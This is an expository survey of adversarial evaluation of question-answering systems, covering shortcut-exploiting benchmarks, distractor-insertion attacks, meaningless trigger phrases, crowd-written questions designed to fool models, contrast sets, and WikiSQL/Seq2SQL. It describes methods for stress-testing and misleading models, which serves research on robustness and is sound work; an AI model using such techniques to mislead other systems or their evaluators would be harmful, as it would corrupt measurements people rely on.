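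The program searches for any remainder that preserves the answer, so the Tesla example does not mean that DrQA had used only "did" in the full question. The first deletion can be more informative than the last. In another passage, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The program first deleted "Broncos" from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The question could then refer to either team, but DrQA still answered "Stanford University", with its confidence almost unchanged at about 0.9.

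Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a system for giving the right answer a high probability and never teaches it to be unsure when a question makes no sense. They therefore trained DrQA further to spread its probability over many answers when given a shortened question. The average remainder grew to 4.97 words, and people's F1 on the new remainders rose to 51.61. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?". DrQA's score on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 77.41 to 78.03. Training on randomly shortened questions did not have the same effect, so the training had to include examples of the system's own mistakes.

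### Tracing an answer to words in the question

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, measured which words contributed to an answer and used the results to design attacks. Their method, integrated gradients, compares the full question *x* with an empty question *x*′:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

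*F* is the probability of the system's answer. As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the input changes from the empty question to the full one. At each point, the gradient gives the effect of a small change in word *i*, and the integral adds up these effects. The contributions of all the words sum to the difference between the answer's probability with the full question and with the empty one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, had already reported that a network answering questions about tables used the name "charles" as a cue for a yes-or-no question.

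Mudrakarta and colleagues tested Neural Programmer, a system that answers a question about a table by translating it into a short program of four operations and running the program on the table. It correctly answered 33.5% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark built on Wikipedia tables. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", its program excluded the last row and returned the nation in the first remaining row. This was correct only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. On a version of the benchmark with altered tables, including reordered rows, accuracy fell to 23%.

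The system also made limited use of the question. Given an empty question, it still produced a program, and on average 36.9% of the operations it chose for real questions matched this default program. It kept more than half its accuracy when the tester deleted everything from the questions except "many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker for words that also occur in the table. In that test, it still received separate information about which columns the original question matched.

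Mudrakarta and colleagues found that words with little meaning often determined the choice of operation. They used such words to write four phrases that should not affect the answer, including "in not a lot of words" and "if its all the same", and attached each to the start or end of every question. Adding "in not a lot of words" at the end reduced accuracy the most, to 10.0%. The system answered only 3.3% of questions correctly in every version. With "please answer" and "do you know", whose words had little influence on the system, it answered 27.1% correctly in every version. This gap is good evidence that the words' measured contributions reflected how the system worked.

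The table system was both overstable and oversensitive. Its answer could stay the same when most of the question was removed, yet adding a phrase that meant nothing could change the answer completely.

Integrated gradients also help explain which ADDSENT distractors succeed. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 distractors on questions that QANet had answered correctly. Distractors that lacked a noun or adjective that had contributed strongly to the original answer failed to mislead QANet 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. In a question about Victoria's economic rank in Australia, "Australia" had contributed strongly to the answer. A distractor about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand had no effect, but a version that kept "Australia" and was placed at the start of the passage misled QANet.

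### Questions meant to need two facts

HotpotQA, a benchmark of about 113,000 questions, was meant to require more than matching a question to one sentence. Crowdworkers saw two Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote a question intended to require both. The system receives these two paragraphs along with eight others that share words with the question. Most of the questions are bridge questions, in which one paragraph identifies a person or thing and the other supplies a fact about it. The rest require a comparison.

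One bridge question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The intended route has two steps:

1. A paragraph on the Lomako Forest Reserve says that it protects the habitat of the bonobo.
2. A paragraph on the bonobo says that people formerly called it the pygmy chimpanzee.

The other eight paragraphs describe places, mostly nature reserves and islands in France and the Caribbean. One mentions goats and another tortoises, but none gives a former name for an animal. A reader can therefore skip the first step and find "pygmy chimpanzee" just by looking for an animal's former name. The reader would find the same answer if the question named a reserve for gorillas.

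Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that could only take such one-step routes because it could not combine facts from two paragraphs. It used BERT to read the question with each paragraph separately, propose an answer, and estimate how likely it was that the paragraph contained none. The system returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. Its F1 was 67.08 on the validation questions, while the best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.76 on a separate hidden test set. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting with its question word, their system still scored 52.13.

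They then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both facts. In another 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo example. Another 26 contained unnecessary conditions. One question was which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures, but the company had only one founder. Eight needed only one fact to begin with, and the other four had faulty or ambiguous reference answers.

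People could use the same shortcuts. Graduate students in natural language processing scored 87.37 on 200 bridge questions with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.06 without the paragraph that held the first fact. The drop was smaller than the hand count would suggest, perhaps because people could guess when only two or three answers were plausible. The students could certainly have combined two facts when necessary, so their score without the paragraph is evidence of a weakness in the questions rather than a limit on their reasoning. For the same reason, the shortcuts don't show that the other systems on the leaderboard are unable to combine facts.

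Some of the benchmark's questions did require two steps. On comparisons that required two facts, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the one-paragraph system scored 54.46, close to chance.

Min and colleagues tried to stop their system from answering the weak questions in one step by replacing the eight distractors with paragraphs that it rated most likely to contain an answer. Its F1 fell to 46.84 but recovered to 60.10 after retraining on similar distractors. The drop evidently came more from disrupting a learned habit than from preventing one-step answers. Scores were also lower when the system searched all of Wikipedia instead of ten given paragraphs, but there much of the difficulty was in finding the evidence, since a question about the reserve does not mention bonobos. With 500 retrieved paragraphs, the system scored 39.12, and adding the two needed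 ones raised this to 53.12.

### Closing the one-step route

In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) found a one-step route to the answer in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One of their examples concerns the singer Sachin Warrier, who used to work for Tata Consultancy Services. The intended route goes from Warrier to the company and then to its headquarters in Mumbai. But no distractor mentions a headquarters, so a system can find "Mumbai" without knowing where Warrier worked. Jiang and Bansal wrote new documents to make the first step necessary.

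Their program, AddDoc, copies the document on the company and changes "Mumbai" to "Delhi" in the copy. It also replaces the company's name with the title of a random Wikipedia article, here "Valencia Street Circuit". The context now mentions two headquarters, and only the link to Warrier determines which one is relevant. Because a random title might reveal which document is fake, the program adds another document that contains the same title. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples and found no fake answer that contradicted the real one.

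They tested a standard network and one designed to focus on different parts of the question in two steps. They also trained a version of each network to identify the evidence sentences labeled in HotpotQA. The table gives exact match scores. The altered test has up to four fake documents for each document that contains the answer.

| System | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, altered test | Training with fakes, ordinary test | Training with fakes, altered test |
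|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Standard, with evidence labels | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step, with evidence labels | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

The standard network lost almost 16 points, and 96.3% of its new errors included text from a fake document. Training it with evidence labels made it more robust even without fake documents, which fits the idea that training on answer labels alone rewards the shortcut. But the two-step network also lost 13 points, so building in two steps did not ensure that the network used them as intended. Training with fake documents recovered most of the lost points. But as with ADDSENT, the same program made the fakes for training and testing.

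Some questions could not be fixed. One asks who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director, but a single sentence about *The Babadook* says both that it was her debut and who produced it. *MuSiQue* (2021) avoided this problem by starting from simple questions. It joins two questions when the second mentions the answer to the first, and keeps combinations that require connected reasoning. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still uses *MuSiQue* as a test, with 2,417 development questions that take two to four steps.

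AddDoc no longer has much effect on language models' scores. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler tested three open models on 2,000 of its examples. Llama-2-13B scored 50.3 without the fake documents and 51.7 with them, and the other two models' scores also changed little. The researchers warn that such a result does not show that a model can reason, since the test may not suit that model. AddDoc's fake documents are unconnected to the rest of the context, so they never provide a complete alternative path to an answer.

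Bhuiya and his co-authors therefore created false routes that included both steps. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. In the real paragraphs, the arena is the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which has 3,677 seats. A program changed "home" to "playoff", and GPT-4 wrote two fake paragraphs to match. One puts the team's playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the other gives that arena 4,500 seats. The fakes replaced existing distractors, so the context still had ten paragraphs.

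| Model | F1, original | F1, with false routes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 |

Linked pairs of fake paragraphs lowered Llama-2-13B's score by 15.2 points, while unlinked pairs lowered it by 7.0. This difference was smaller for Llama-2-70B and Mixtral, and slightly reversed for GPT-3.5. Llama-2-13B seems to have followed some of the false routes from beginning to end. A model that goes from the playoff games to the Maple Leaf Arena and then to its 4,500 seats has combined two facts, but it has overlooked that the question was about home games.

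The evidence that people would avoid this mistake is weaker than the paper suggests. Five participants answered 49 altered questions in multiple-choice form, seeing only the relevant sentences. Their average accuracy was 70.6%, or 84.6% under a more lenient score based mainly on majority answers. There was no comparison with unaltered questions. Some of the differences are also slight. For example, a hockey team plays some of its playoff games at home, so the Maple Leaf Arena is not an absurd answer.

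In a separate test, Llama-2-13B answered each two-step question and its two component questions. In 25% of cases, it answered both components correctly but failed the full question, which suggests difficulty in combining facts. In another 10.7%, it answered the full question correctly despite getting at least one component wrong. These cases made up about a fifth of its correct answers, compared with nearly half for earlier systems trained on HotpotQA.

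### Reading the passage or recalling it

The same study removed the paragraph that links the two facts. Llama-2-13B scored 44.2 on these incomplete examples and 68.7 on a different set of complete ones. For a system trained only on HotpotQA, a score of 44.2 without the linking paragraph would point to a shortcut in the remaining text. A language model may also know the answer already, because its training data usually includes Wikipedia. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) uses the term "zero comprehension" for questions that people can answer from world knowledge without the text.

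Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's familiarity with a passage affects its accuracy. They found other versions of passages from six benchmarks in Wikipedia's editing history. For benchmarks whose answers are spans, they kept only versions that still contained a reference answer. They then asked each model every question without its passage and discarded the questions it got right. For the rest, they measured how similar the edited passage was to the article of the same title in the model's training data, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and calculated accuracy for each range of similarity.

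Across eight models, accuracy generally fell as the passage became less familiar. The largest reported fall was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 answered 71.1% correctly when the passage's similarity to the original article was above 0.9, and 12.5% when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. The second figure is far below the 50% that guessing would give because Wu and colleagues had removed the questions that the model answered correctly from memory. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would therefore score zero, so the figures measure how often the passage changed the model's answer from wrong to right. However, few edited passages are likely to differ so much from the original, so the 12.5% may rest on a small number of questions.

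Longer edits, missing details or poor wording might also have made the less familiar passages harder. To check, Wu and colleagues gave samples from four of the datasets to doctoral students. Their accuracy did not consistently fall as similarity decreased, so unanswerable passages probably did not cause the models' difficulty. The effect varied by benchmark. The average slope was 83.5 for a later version of SQuAD, a loss of about eight percentage points for each drop of 0.1 in similarity, and 23.9 for HotpotQA. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

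The models had failed the same questions without a passage, so these results do not mean that they recalled the answers instead of reading. Familiar wording may have helped them retrieve stored information, or it may have been easier for them to process, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The largest model that Wu and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters. They could not test stronger proprietary models because the method requires access to the training data, which the developers had not released.

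## Questions written by people to defeat a model

Programs made most of the altered passages and questions described so far, and a program can only make the kinds of changes its designer thought of, while a person can try others. In human-in-the-loop adversarial collection, a writer drafts a question, sees the model's answer, and revises the question until the model gets it wrong. Other people then try to answer the question to check that it is valid, and the researchers discard it if those people can't.

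### Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, collected questions without using a model but gave their writers a similar aim. Their dataset, SQuAD 2.0, combines the original SQuAD, in which every question has an answer, with 53,775 questions by crowdworkers that the paragraph does not answer. Each new question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. The workers saw the original questions on the same paragraph, which encouraged them to write similar ones.

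One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It doesn't name the treaty, so the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" can't be answered from the paragraph. A system that searches for the name of a law near the words "1937 treaty" will choose the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

A system scores 100 on an unanswerable question if it abstains and 0 if it answers. Almost half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9. The best of the three systems that Rajpurkar and his co-authors tested scored 66.3, compared with 85.8 on the original SQuAD. People scored 89.5, but that figure comes from a majority vote of about five workers per question, so a single careful reader would probably score somewhat lower.

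The researchers also trained and tested this system on unanswerable questions that a program had generated using ADDSENT's substitutions. Its F1 was 89.6 on these and 67.6 on the human-written ones in the development set. It had trained on examples of each kind, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the difference. The human questions were more varied. In a sample of 100, only 41 relied on an antonym or a changed name, number or date, which are the changes ADDSENT makes. Others, for example, added a negation or a condition that nothing in the paragraph met. Seven of the 100 did have an answer, so even a perfect reader would be marked wrong on a few questions.

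### Quiz questions rewritten against a computer

In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) gave writers an interface that, as they typed, displayed a model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had influenced the model most. The writers came from Quizbowl, a competition in which a host reads out a paragraph of clues about a person, place or work, starting with the hardest. Players interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

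The paper describes how a writer revised a question about Johannes Brahms to defeat a model that matches the question's words to stored text. The first sentence said that Karl Ferdinand Pohl had shown this composer the pieces behind his "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", and the model answered correctly almost at once. The writer saw that Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article and replaced it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein". The model then guessed Chopin. A later sentence gave the title of the variations, which the model recognised, so the writer put the title into German. Both edits removed words that the model could match, but a player who knew the music would still be able to answer.

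115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against the retrieval system and 406 against a neural network. Experienced players correctly answered 89.7% of a sample of 60, compared with 84.2% of 60 ordinary championship questions, and they interrupted earlier on the new questions. Computers found the new questions much harder. Those written against the retrieval system lowered the accuracy of a neural network that no writer had seen from 54.1% to 32.4%. The best Quizbowl system of the time, which had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions in 2017, lost 300–30 to a comparable team on 40 of the new ones.

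Questions written against the neural network hardly affected the retrieval system. Wallace and colleagues attribute this partly to clues that neither system had seen in training. The retrieval system mostly ignored such clues, but one about "the history of shaving" stopped the neural network from using a later clue it had recognised before.

Quizbowl questions come without a passage, so some of these failures only show that a system lacked a fact. In a sample of 100 questions, 26% contained new clues, which can cause such failures. The 38% that paraphrased familiar clues are better evidence about understanding, as are the few that required a calculation. One of the calculation questions asked for the number that is 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae, and the system answered "Battle of Thermopylae" instead of 450.

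### Three models in the loop

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used SQuAD's passages, which removes the doubt about missing facts. A crowdworker wrote a question and highlighted its answer in the passage, and the model answered the same question. If the F1 between the two answers was above 40, the worker had failed to beat the model and had to try again. The low threshold prevents a worker from winning just because the model answered "New York City" instead of "New York".

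Bartolo and colleagues repeated the exercise with BiDAF, the larger BERT and the larger RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD. Workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. Each model's set has 10,000 training questions, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing, and the three sets together are called AdversarialQA. Three other people tried to answer each development and test question, and the researchers kept it if at least one matched the writer's answer. About 88% of the questions written against BiDAF passed, and 83% of those written against RoBERTa.

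The table gives F1 on the test questions. The first three rows show new copies of the models, trained only on SQuAD. The fourth shows RoBERTa after training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets.

| Reader | Ordinary SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
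| RoBERTa, trained on all sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| People | not measured | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Workers could submit only questions that the original model had failed, so its exact match score on the resulting set was 0. Copies of the model that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples answered between 11.6% and 18.9% of these questions exactly right, so the original had failed some of them only because of chance details of its training run.

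The human scores are well below the 91.2 reported for SQuAD, partly because each question here has only one reference answer, which also lowers the models' scores on ordinary SQuAD. But people did worse as the model in the loop got stronger, so writers who had to work harder to beat the model also made questions harder for other people.

Questions written to defeat a weaker model were much easier for a stronger one. RoBERTa scored 64.3 on the questions written against BiDAF, three times BiDAF's score. Training on all the sets brought RoBERTa within five points of people on those questions, but left it 21 points behind on the questions written against RoBERTa itself. Bartolo and colleagues therefore warn that a set built with a weak model may become outdated.

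The questions written to defeat BiDAF were also useful as training data. After training on 10,000 of them, RoBERTa scored 39.9 on the questions written to defeat RoBERTa, compared with 41.0 after training on 10,000 questions of that kind and 22.1 after training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions. In a hand count, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57 of 100 SQuAD questions but only 8 of 100 questions from the BiDAF set, which suggests that the adversarial questions mostly could not be answered by matching their words to a sentence in the passage.

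### Small edits that change the answer

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) kept models out of the writing, because a set built around one model's failures may reflect that model's peculiarities. Experts, in most cases the people who had created the benchmark, took existing test examples and made small edits that usually changed the right answer. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Contrast sets test for overstability, because most of the original wording remains and a surface cue that led to the right answer before should now lead to the wrong one.

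A pair from MATRES, a benchmark on the order of events, illustrates the scoring:

- Original: "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." The picking came before the progression.
- Edited: the same sentence with "before" in place of "once". The picking now came after the progression.

A system that always chooses "before" for these two verbs gets one of the two right. Its accuracy on the pair is 50%, but its consistency is 0, because consistency gives credit only when every answer in the set is correct. For *M* sets, where *C*<sub>j</sub> contains the original example and its edits, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, the consistency of system *f* is

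$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ \prod_{(x,y)\in C_j}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so one wrong answer makes the product for the whole set 0. The table gives results for MATRES and four reading comprehension benchmarks, each with a system that was at or near the best of its time. The first two score columns give F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES, and accuracy for the others.

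| Benchmark | What it tests | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATRES | Order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | What a pronoun or name refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a described effect to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

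Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on examples that others in the team had edited. They scored 95.2 on the original Quoref questions and 88.4 on the edited ones, and lost three points on ROPES. They didn't run this check on DROP, where the system's score fell most. Some DROP edits added a reasoning step, which could make a question harder for anyone. But the system scored higher on those edits (67.5) than on edits that only changed the order of events (47.3), so the extra steps can't be the only cause of the drop.

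A low consistency score also needs careful interpretation because it partly results from low accuracy. ROPES has one edit per original. If the system's errors on the two were unrelated, it would get both right about 15.5% of the time (0.477 × 0.325), close to the 17.6% reported. A sentence parser in the same study provides clearer evidence of a fixed bias. The parser had to decide which word a phrase modifies. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words describe the talks, while in "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three describe the demanding. Guessing between the two options would get both sentences right 25% of the time, but the parser did so only 17.3% of the time. It seems to have favored one attachment for each group of words, regardless of the phrase's content.

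Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on a contrast set would prove less than a low one, because experts can try only a few of the possible edits. The experts also made these sets after the benchmarks had been in use for some time, when they already knew some of the systems' weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the creators of new benchmarks release contrast sets from the start.

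### Is the test fair to the model that helped build it?

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, argue that evaluation sets built to defeat one model may penalise that model more than its rivals. Most of their evidence comes from automatic filtering, in which a program removes the examples that simple classifiers can solve using one network's internal representations. They compared 18 networks on four benchmarks. On one benchmark, where guessing scores about 33%, most networks scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest network. Almost every network fell in the rankings when the filter used its own representations. The order of the other networks also changed from filter to filter, and filters based on stronger networks kept more of the examples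 on which human annotators had disagreed.

Phang and colleagues have less evidence on questions written by people. In ANLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa scored markedly below chance on the rounds in which writers had targeted it, while most other models scored at chance. AdversarialQA showed signs of the same bias against targeted models, but only two of the models its writers targeted were among the 18 tested, and Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from it.

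In *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa beat BERT by 3.8 points on the questions written against BiDAF and by 7.6 on those written against BERT, but lost to it by 2.2 on those written against RoBERTa. Changing the targeted model was thus enough to reverse the ranking. However, both models scored about 60 points lower on the questions written against RoBERTa than on ordinary SQuAD, so most of the difficulty was common to both. That set is therefore better evidence of a shared weakness than of which model reads better. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the targeted model to measure how hard a set is.

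### Is adversarial data good for training?

If adversarial questions expose a model's shortcuts, training on them might improve its reading comprehension in general. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups worked on the same passages for the same basic pay, and those facing a model earned a bonus for each question that fooled it. The 741 crowdworkers wrote more than 150,000 questions.

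The researchers then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions. Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa's exact match score on the three sets from *Beat the AI* was 6.2 to 9.3 points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, the models trained on ordinary questions typically did better.

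Kaushik and colleagues also separated the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. For each passage, they replaced the questions that had fooled BERT with a random sample of all the attempts, including those that had not fooled it. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on about 11,300 questions of each type.

| Training questions | Test on questions that fooled BERT | Test on ordinary questions |
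|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 71.2 | 84.8 |
| Random attempts to fool BERT | 69.8 | 87.8 |
| Ordinary | 65.3 | 88.9 |

Keeping only the questions that defeated the model raised the score on the adversarial test by 1.4 points but lowered it on ordinary questions by 3.0. Most of the benefit of adversarial questions evidently came from how people write when they are trying to be difficult, and selecting the model's failures made the training data less representative.

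Training on both kinds of question partly answers the objection. When Bartolo and colleagues added the questions written against RoBERTa to the full SQuAD training set, RoBERTa's F1 on those questions rose from 26.7 to 45.9 and its score on ordinary SQuAD stayed at about 86. But Kaushik and colleagues also added adversarial questions to an existing training set, and the pattern on the 12 other datasets was similar to before. Mixing therefore protects the score on the original benchmark but doesn't make the model better at reading in general. Adversarial questions can still be a good test of a model even if training on them doesn't improve its general reading.

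### Repeated rounds, and measuring when a set is out of date

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) responded to several of these problems with *Dynabench*, a web platform for collecting questions in rounds. Each round starts with the best current model. People try to fool it, others check the results, and developers can train on the new questions before the next round. For question answering, the *Beat the AI* questions served as the first round. In the second, people tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on those questions and SQuAD. When stronger models catch up with a set of questions, a new set replaces it as the benchmark.

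The platform can limit the bias against one model by using several target models with different designs, as it did in a new round for ANLI. Kiela and colleagues defend adversarial questions against the charge that they are untypical by arguing that worst-case performance is more interesting than average performance for systems that people will rely on in critical settings. They also propose measuring progress directly by the share of attempts that fool the model, which was below one in ten in the later rounds of ANLI. This share depends on who writes the questions, however, and they expect expert linguists to succeed more often than crowdworkers. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare, because the questions change along with the model.

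Researchers still use the older sets with language models, though often for a different purpose. Wu and colleagues included the questions written against RoBERTa in their study of edited Wikipedia passages, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 lost accuracy on these questions too as the passages became less familiar. Its scores cannot be compared with the human F1 of 73.7, because Wu and colleagues left out questions the model could already answer and counted any response that contained a reference answer as correct.

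A question set is adversarial only as long as people do better on it than models, and the simplest measure of this is the gap between their scores. On the questions written against BiDAF, RoBERTa trailed people by 14.2 points after training on SQuAD and by 4.4 after training on all the sets. But the average gap depends on which people and models took the test, and it can be widened by faulty questions that models get wrong for the wrong reason. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) therefore designed AdvScore, which accounts for differences in ability among both people and models and also identifies poor questions. They applied it to 9,347 human responses and the predictions of ten language models to track how much models had improved between 2020 and 2024, and used it to guide the writing of a new question set, AdvQA.

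## WikiSQL, Seq2SQL and the rise of benchmark scores

Scores on questions about tables rose as quickly as scores on passages had. In 2017, Zhong and colleagues released the WikiSQL dataset and a parser, Seq2SQL, whose queries returned the correct result for 59.4% of the test questions. *A Comprehensive Exploration on WikiSQL with Table-Aware Word Contextualization* (Hwang, Yim and colleagues, 2019) reported 89.6% for its parser, SQLova, and 88.3% for crowdworkers who answered a sample of the same questions. Better language processing explains some of this rise, and features of WikiSQL that make its queries easy to predict explain the rest.

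### Writing the query before the question

Zhong and colleagues started with SQL queries and had crowdworkers write a question for each, so the workers did not need to know SQL. The more obvious method, collecting questions first, would have required experts to write the queries.

1. A program took tables from Wikipedia and discarded those with fewer than five rows or columns, a blank column name or very long cells. It also deleted each table's last row, which often holds totals.
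2. It generated six random queries for each table. A query selected one column, sometimes with a count, maximum or minimum, and set conditions using values from the table or, for numbers, from the column's range. The program kept only queries that returned something, and removed any condition that made no difference to the result.
3. It used a template to turn each query into a crude question.
4. A crowdworker saw the crude question and the first four rows of the table, and paraphrased the question.
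5. Two other workers checked whether the paraphrase meant the same as the crude question. It stayed in the dataset if at least one of them approved it and if turning one version into the other took more than ten single-character edits.

This explains oddities such as "How many CFL teams are from York College?", since a program had randomly chosen to count the CFL team column. It also affects the wording, because the workers paraphrased a sentence that a program had filled in from the query, while people who query a database may not know its column names. Changing two or three words was enough to pass the ten-character rule, so a paraphrase could easily keep the column name.

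WikiSQL contains 80,654 questions on 24,241 tables, while GeoQuery, an older dataset about geography, has 880 questions and eight tables. Zhong and colleagues assigned each WikiSQL table to only one of the training, development and test sets, so every test question is about a table that is new to the parser. This made little difference to at least one parser. In *SQLNet*, Xu, Liu and Song (2017) reshuffled the data so that every table also appeared in training, and their parser's execution accuracy rose only from 68.0% to 70.3%. The same program generated the queries for all the tables, and the regular patterns it produced are just as useful to a parser on an unfamiliar table.

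### What the format leaves out

Every WikiSQL query uses one table, selects one column and applies at most one aggregation, such as a count. Each condition compares a column with a value using "=", ">" or "<", and all conditions must hold at once. No query sorts, groups or contains another query. The question "Who went to the same college as Frank Hoffman?" does not fit this format, because a parser that cannot see the table's cells would need one query to find Hoffman's college and another to find the other players who went there.

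Most of the queries are simpler than even this format allows. *Question Generation from SQL Queries Improves Neural Semantic Parsing* (2018) reports that 69.1% of training queries have exactly one condition and 24.1% have two. The average score therefore depends mainly on the easiest type. In *Semantic Parsing with Syntax- and Table-Aware SQL Generation*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) reported that their parser, STAMP, had an execution accuracy of 80.2% on queries with one condition, 65.4% on those with two and 48.2% on those with three or more.

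Zhong and colleagues say that one reason for hiding the cells from the parser is that a database's contents may be confidential. Because the parser can't look up how the table spells a name, the task also assumes that every value in a condition appears word for word in the question, so the parser only has to find and copy it.

Skill with WikiSQL's format did not carry over well to other questions about tables. Sun and colleagues tested STAMP, trained on WikiSQL, on WikiTableQuestions, the benchmark Mudrakarta and colleagues used to test Neural Programmer. STAMP answered 14.5% of the questions correctly, while the best systems trained for that benchmark scored about 44%. Half of the benchmark's eight question types, including those that need arithmetic, do not occur in WikiSQL.

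### How Seq2SQL builds a query

Zhong and colleagues began with an existing neural parser that writes a query one word at a time from a large vocabulary. The parser tended to choose words that were common in training. For a question about Doug Battaglia's pick number, it wrote the condition `Player = doug`.

They then restricted the output to words in the input, which consisted of the column names, the question and a short list of SQL keywords. A network of this type is called a pointer network. At each step *s* it gives every input word *t* a score,

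$$\alpha_{s,t} = W \tanh\left(U g_s + V h_t\right)$$

and copies the word with the highest score into the query. Here *h*<sub>t</sub> is the network's representation of the input word in its context, *g*<sub>s</sub> represents the state of the query so far, and *W*, *U* and *V* are learned weights. Rare words such as "battaglia" are no longer at a disadvantage, because the network only has to point to them.

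Seq2SQL goes further and divides the query into three parts, each with its own component:

- A classifier chooses the aggregation. It weights the words of the question by relevance, so that "how many" can lead to `COUNT`, and can also choose no aggregation.
- A second component compares the question with each column name and selects one whole column.
- A pointer network writes the `WHERE` clause word by word.

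For the York question, the correct outputs are `COUNT`, `CFL Team` and `College = York`. Predicting the first two separately reduced the share of invalid queries from 7.9% to 4.8%. Many of the invalid queries had named a column that did not exist, which can easily happen when a network has to assemble a name such as "Miles (km)" from four pieces.

The `WHERE` clause was harder to train. Standard training rewards the network for giving a high probability to each next word of the reference query, so it penalises a correct clause whose conditions are in a different order, just as logical form accuracy does. Zhong and colleagues therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries outputs and receives a reward for each. After ordinary training, Seq2SQL sampled a `WHERE` clause from its own probabilities, ran the complete query on the table and received the reward

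$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the query is not valid SQL} \\ -1 & \text{if it is valid but returns the wrong result} \\ +1 & \text{if it returns the correct result} \end{cases}$$

For the York question, `College = York` earns +1. `Player = York` is valid but gives a count of 0, so it earns −1, and a clause with a nonexistent column earns −2. The training loss is the negative of the expected reward, and its gradient for one sampled clause is approximately

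$$\nabla L \approx -R\, \nabla \sum_t \log p(y_t)$$

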